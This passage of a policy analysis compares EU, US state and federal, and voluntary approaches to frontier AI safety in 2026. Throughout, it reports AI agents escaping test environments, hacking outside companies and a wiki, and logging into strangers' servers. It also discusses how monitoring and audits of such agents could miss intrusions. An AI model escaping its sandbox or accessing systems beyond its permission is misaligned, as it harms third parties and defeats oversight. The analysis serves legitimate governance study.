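The Commission's first case may depend on how far the Act applies to research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, days later, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI incident: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

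Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and used its new powers to send formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

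The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties on systemic risk apply only once a model is on the market. On this reading, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the breach or even to assess the risk of it beforehand.

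The Commission could reply that OpenAI also has models on the market, and that Article 55 requires their developer to assess systemic risks from their "development" as well as their use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be stronger if one of the two models in the agent was already on sale, or if Anthropic was testing versions of Claude that customers could use. It would be weaker for a model the company built separately and never released.

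Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI did not intend its agent to leave the laboratory. A court would probably have to stretch the definition to cover an accident.

Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes testing from internal deployment. In its view, the Act can apply once a company's own staff start using a system for their work, even if no customer ever uses it. A model that engineers use to write a company's commercial software could therefore be covered, while the same model being tested a month earlier would not be. This distinction protects ordinary experiments from regulators, but it also gives the Commission the least power during testing, when developers know least about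 what a new model might do.

SB 53 has no comparable exemption for companies, and the framework it requires must address internal use. But it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as one involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage from the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the agent had used deception of that kind. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not apply to an escape that caused little harm and involved no such deception.

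### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government can also use a law that predates frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that it sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

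A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment, but its engineers know the environment is connected to the internet. The commission could bring a case without showing that any model had escaped. State laws may help it find such cases, because a developer that publishes a detailed safety framework gives investigators more statements to check.

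Consumer law is harder to apply to dangers that have little to do with customers. A model that helps someone make a weapon mostly harms people who never bought the model, and a developer that makes no claims about biological risk hasn't deceived anyone about it. The commission could argue that releasing the model was unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits.

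The demands came from an agency using powers that Congress gave it, so Trump did not need a new AI order. The demands may affect developers more than a voluntary framework does, because a company that ignores a valid demand can be taken to court.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump signed EO 14365 on 11 December 2025. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

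- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous.
- The department also had to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
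- White House advisers had to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order can't do this on its own authority. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners, even where state procedural rules would have prevented it. The Court ruled that the memorandum did not bind Texas, although Bush had a much stronger claim to authority over foreign affairs than Trump has over state rules for AI companies.

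The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that SB 53 unduly burdens trade between states, but that argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A claim that compulsory safety reports violate free speech might do better, though courts have long accepted many disclosure rules for businesses.

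The Justice Department first intervened in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump had criticised in the order. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one the following month. The lawsuit may have influenced legislators, but they had postponed the original law before the federal government got involved.

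Congress may not have authorised the funding conditions, just as it had not authorised those in Trump's earlier order on sanctuary cities. It created the broadband programme and set its terms in 2021, before most state AI laws existed. A state could also choose to keep its law and forgo the money.

Trump's order does not appear to have deterred New York. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after he signed the order, and the state was registering developers eleven months later. Pozza, Scott and White think the Act is in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law, but that tension has no legal effect until Congress acts or a court rules against the state.

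California and New York each let a state office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules, as long as the federal version is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option breaks state law if it fails to follow the federal document. NIST could therefore write guidance on incident reporting under an executive directive, and the two states could make it enforceable against developers that opted in. Davis Polk found no federal incident reporting standard that would qualify.

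SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. For example, a contract could forbid a developer from reporting an incident on a classified system to California.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over state laws by passing a federal one. Pending bills include the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

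The effect of any federal bill on safety practice will depend heavily on both the state laws it preempts and the duties it imposes. If Congress set national reporting rules as a minimum, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress made its rules the only ones, developers would complete a single set of forms, but a weak federal rule would replace stronger state ones. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding any duties, developers could stop publishing the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

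Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a much stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

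Most of this would need a statute, because a president has no general power to stop a private training run. The proposed waiting period also covers internal use, which EO 14409 does not.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic already has the staff to write risk assessments and host evaluators, so the cost would weigh more on a smaller company trying to catch up. Limiting the law to the most advanced developers would reduce that problem but not remove it, because a successful challenger would eventually cross the threshold. But some duties would most burden the leaders, including Anthropic, since a company in second place has less to lose from a rule that makes the leader wait 90 days.

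Sacks's criticism also applies to the EO 14409 framework, which the largest developers commented on in private. In a legislature, their competitors can at least see the text and propose amendments.

### The six tests

| Test | Statute | Executive directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every developer above the threshold, including those that sell nothing to the government | Agencies; developers only through contracts, grants or powers in existing statutes |
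| Speed | Under nine months from introduction to signature for SB 53; more than five years from proposal to enforcement for the EU's duties | Two months from signature to finished framework for EO 14409 |
| Penalty | Fines that range from trivial to very large | No stated penalty for refusing early access; possible loss of contracts or new export controls |
| Durability | Lasts until a legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a higher law overrides it | Lasts until the president or a successor changes it |
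| Openness to scrutiny | Public text and published safety frameworks; confidential incident reports | Public order; unpublished framework and classified benchmarks |
| Access to expertise | Can compel information, but needs specialists to interpret it | Can draw on NSA and CAISI testers, if developers provide access |

The speed advantage of directives over statutes is smaller than it appears in the table. Trump could respond to Mythos within two months because he asked developers to cooperate instead of compelling them. Legislatures can also move faster by copying from one another's laws, as New York did when it adopted California's definitions.

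A statute's durability can become a problem when its definitions become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Until then, the law doesn't cover a model that reaches dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations. The NSA's director can designate such a model under EO 14409 as soon as tests reveal its hacking ability.

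The laws do not guarantee that regulators will understand what they receive. New York's office had one full-time employee three months before its law was due to take effect, while the NSA has specialists who can attack a test network. A state could hire outside evaluators, or Congress could give CAISI a statutory right to test models and share its findings with states. The second option would combine federal expertise with a power that a new president could not revoke.

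### What developers changed

SB 53 changed less at the leading companies than one would expect from its list of duties. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, in addition to its existing safety policy. The practical difference is that the attorney general can now sue if the company doesn't follow the framework. It is harder to find evidence that any developer ran a new test or delayed a model because of the law.

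New York's law had not taken effect by early December, so developers were mostly preparing for it. Davis Polk advised them to reuse their California procedures and check whether they could report incidents quickly enough. Because New York's deadline is shorter, a company might keep staff on call to decide within three days whether an event must be reported.

The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so OpenAI may have reported more than the Act required. OpenAI and Anthropic also answered the AI Office's formal requests. The public record does not show whether either company changed its test environments because of the Act or because the escapes had embarrassed it.

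The Federal Trade Commission's investigation could lead to more direct changes. Anthropic has said the investigation might bring significant costs and affect how the company designs its models, but it has not reported any such change yet. The export controls of June 2026 produced a new safeguard on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, and none of the statutes has a documented technical effect that fast.

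California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual reports on safety incidents in January 2027. The reports will combine the incidents and leave out developers' names, so readers may learn how often companies reported a problem but not which company fixed it.

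## Voluntary standards and company pledges compared with executive directives

Developers first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, after governments had pressed them for public promises and standards bodies had described what managing AI risk involves. California now requires these frameworks, and New York will require them from January. Companies can promise things that a president has no power to order, and officials can later copy those promises into binding rules.

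### NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had required in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations contributed. The framework is for anyone who builds or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans:

- Govern. The bank decides who is responsible for the chatbot and who may switch it off.
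- Map. Staff write down who will use it and what could go wrong, such as a customer borrowing on the basis of a false interest rate.
- Measure. They test how often it gives wrong answers, and to whom.
- Manage. They decide whether the results are acceptable, fix what they can and plan for failures.

Within these functions NIST lists 72 more specific outcomes, but it deliberately sets no level of acceptable risk. If the chatbot quotes a wrong rate once in 500 conversations, one bank could release it and another could refuse, and both would be following the framework. A frontier developer has the same problem on a larger scale. It can learn from the framework how to organise and document a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but not what result should stop a release.

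NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the framework, is closer to frontier safety practice. The risks it lists include easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it still contains no threshold.

NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028, but the AI Action Plan brought revision forward. The deletions the plan recommended would greatly affect work on fairness but have very little effect on tests of dangerous capabilities.

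### A standard that auditors can certify

Accredited auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023, whereas NIST does not certify companies for following its AI Risk Management Framework. The auditor checks whether the company has a working management system for AI, with a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting mistakes. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller annual audits during that time.

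Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it is not a safety rating for any model. An auditor could confirm that a developer assesses risks on schedule and records who approved each release, but never test whether the model can break into a network. Customers still find the certificate useful because they don't each have to send the supplier their own questionnaire.

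### When a directive or a law cites a standard

A voluntary document becomes a requirement when someone with authority refers to it. Biden tried this in EO 14110 by telling the homeland security secretary to build NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Agencies then had 240 days from the guidelines' publication to take steps toward making suitable parts of them mandatory. The department published the guidelines in April 2024, so the deadline fell in late December. Trump revoked the order less than a month later, and no mandate appears to have followed.

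States have used the gentler method of rewarding companies that follow a standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 law offered a similar defence for following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the legislature replaced the law before it took effect.

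The Texas defence refers to the "latest version" of the NIST profile, and NIST belongs to the executive branch. A president who tells NIST to rewrite the profile therefore also changes what a company must do to use the defence, without any vote in Texas.

The European Union has linked a voluntary document more closely to a statute. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has to show this in its own way.

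### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments at Biden's White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information on managing risks with governments, researchers and one another
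- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks
- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

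Some of these commitments are much easier to keep than others. Almost any AI company could point to a project that might help with cancer, but protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service is expensive and may be more than any company can do. The companies also limited their model-specific commitments to models more powerful than any available in mid-2023, so they promised little about products already on sale. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

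Britain and South Korea obtained a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and four joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The 2023 commitments had no such rule. But each company could choose its own thresholds.

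### What compliance studies found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had by then made the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and gave each company points for what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was just over 50%.

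Security of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that customers and officials had no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, though a company with excellent security may simply not have disclosed it. The overall average also depends on who signed, and the signatories included Adobe and Palantir, which are not leading developers of frontier models.

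The simplest check on the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 published policies in its December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 came from Seoul signatories. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu, were therefore missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline.

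Counting published documents can make a company look better than it should if its document has little substance. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft that covered only future models, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. Google had a framework on time but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the accompanying safety report, which appeared weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it had honoured its commitments, and the dispute could not be resolved because no one is responsible for interpreting them.

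### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump obtained a third set of promises on 29 September 2026, the day he signed EO 14434 on terminology. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), as well as Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the meeting, but neither signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, are not parties to the accord.

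Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
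2. An internal team. The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company repairs any faults.

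The clause on hacking came after models had escaped from test environments. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases, and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

If a model under test again logs in to a stranger's server, the company's monitoring should, under the accord, detect the intrusion and stop it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team finds out why, the auditor checks the repair, and the board committee gets a report. Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but a bank also has a supervisor who can read the reports and order changes. The accord's four layers end at the company's own board. The signatories did not promise to publish the audits, set a danger threshold or delay a release.

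The audit is also narrow, because whether controls are "operating as intended" depends on what the company intended. A developer that plans to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions could pass by reviewing exactly that many, even if a serious intrusion would usually go unnoticed. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

The second layer may be the most useful, if companies take the word "empower" seriously. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The employees who saw the danger lacked the authority to make the company act.

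### From a promise to a timetable

The accord had no dates, and a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force took on the job of setting them. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. SpaceX appears in the list in place of xAI, which it bought in February.

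| Due | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the board's independent committee |

Outsiders can check most of these, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But auditors have to be in place a month before the standards they will audit, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The wording about the board meeting is weaker than the rest. The companies "will aim to" hold it, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

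The task force meets the signatories and asks about their progress, which no government body did for the earlier pledges. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force cannot fine a company that misses a date, but after the export controls of June, no signatory would ignore it lightly.

### Company policies, where promises become practice

An engineer deciding whether a model can be released is more likely to consult the company's own safety policy than an accord. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In most of these policies, the company names a dangerous capability, describes a test for it, and lists the safeguards that must be ready before it releases a model with that capability or, for some dangers, trains the model further.

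The mechanism has worked publicly at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards, including filters on dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights.

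A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The third version, issued in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk, a roadmap for safety work and outside review in some cases. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

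Two months after the revision, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and limited access to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. The company still held back a product without the old rule to force it. But customers and officials had to trust its judgement, whereas the earlier policy had given them a written promise to point to. Both revisions also happened because a company that binds itself alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, and only a rule that covers all of them removes that disadvantage.

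### The six tests

| Test | Published standards | Pledges and company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody, until a law, directive or contract cites the standard | Nobody in law; signatories by their word |
| Speed | About two years from statute to publication for NIST's framework | One meeting for the accord, then three months to its first deadlines |
| Penalty | Loss of a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001; none for NIST's framework | Embarrassment; a consumer protection case if a promise misleads customers |
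| Durability | Outlasts presidents, but NIST can revise its own text | Lasts as long as the company wants it to |
| Openness to scrutiny | Anyone can read NIST's framework; ISO sells its standard, and audit reports are usually private | The promises are public, but much of the evidence is not |
| Access to expertise | Broad, including critics and customers | Deep, because the people who build the models write the rules |

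Pledges do better than executive directives on one of these tests and worse on most of the others. A president can order officials to act and dismiss those who refuse, while breaking a pledge has no specific consequence. People harmed by a model cannot rely on a pledge either. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach is based on a California computer crime statute, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

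Voluntary agreements can cover more than executive directives. In EO 14409, Trump asked for access only to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and only shortly before release. The accord also covers alignment and biological and chemical threats, and it applies during training. Trump could not have ordered any of that without a statute, but he could ask six executives at the White House to agree to it.

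Voluntary commitments and executive directives differ less in durability than the table suggests. Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day back in office, but the companies' 2023 commitments, which Biden's officials had intended as a first step toward the order, remained in place. It is unclear whether companies still consult them.

### Do pledges prepare binding rules or forestall them?

Biden's officials presented the 2023 commitments as preparation for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, both of which they promised in the same announcement. Congress never passed the legislation, but Biden issued the order 101 days after the announcement. It required companies to report on two subjects from the commitments, red-team tests and the security of model weights.

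State and European lawmakers went further. The Seoul signatories had agreed to write safety frameworks, and within two years California was requiring large developers to publish and follow them. Legislators had examples to copy, and companies that already had a framework had less reason to oppose the California bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before Governor Newsom signed it.

The signatories of the 2026 accord left room for the same thing, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) instead welcomed it as a path toward a standard of self-regulation. He considered it in many ways a positive step, but one that left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

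That reading is close to Trump's own. He called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and continues to oppose federal legislation. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the matter settled. Governments elsewhere have moved the same way, stressing "industry-led voluntary measures" in their declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi. MeriTalk noted that this was a change of tone from the first summit in 2023. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

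Congress had failed to pass a frontier AI law for three years before anyone signed the accord, so the accord did not cause the deadlock. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made his chamber's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive. But a pledge can make inaction more comfortable, because a member of Congress who doesn't want to vote on AI can now say that the companies have hired auditors.

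The record so far suggests that pledges supply the content of later rules but don't create the political will to pass them. Legislators in California, New York and the EU wanted to act, and voluntary frameworks made their work easier. In Washington, the president prefers self-regulation, so voluntary frameworks are the policy. The signatories could change that by asking Congress to require the external audit for every frontier developer, including Amazon and Microsoft. They would give up little, since they have already promised to do it and their competitors would face the same requirement.
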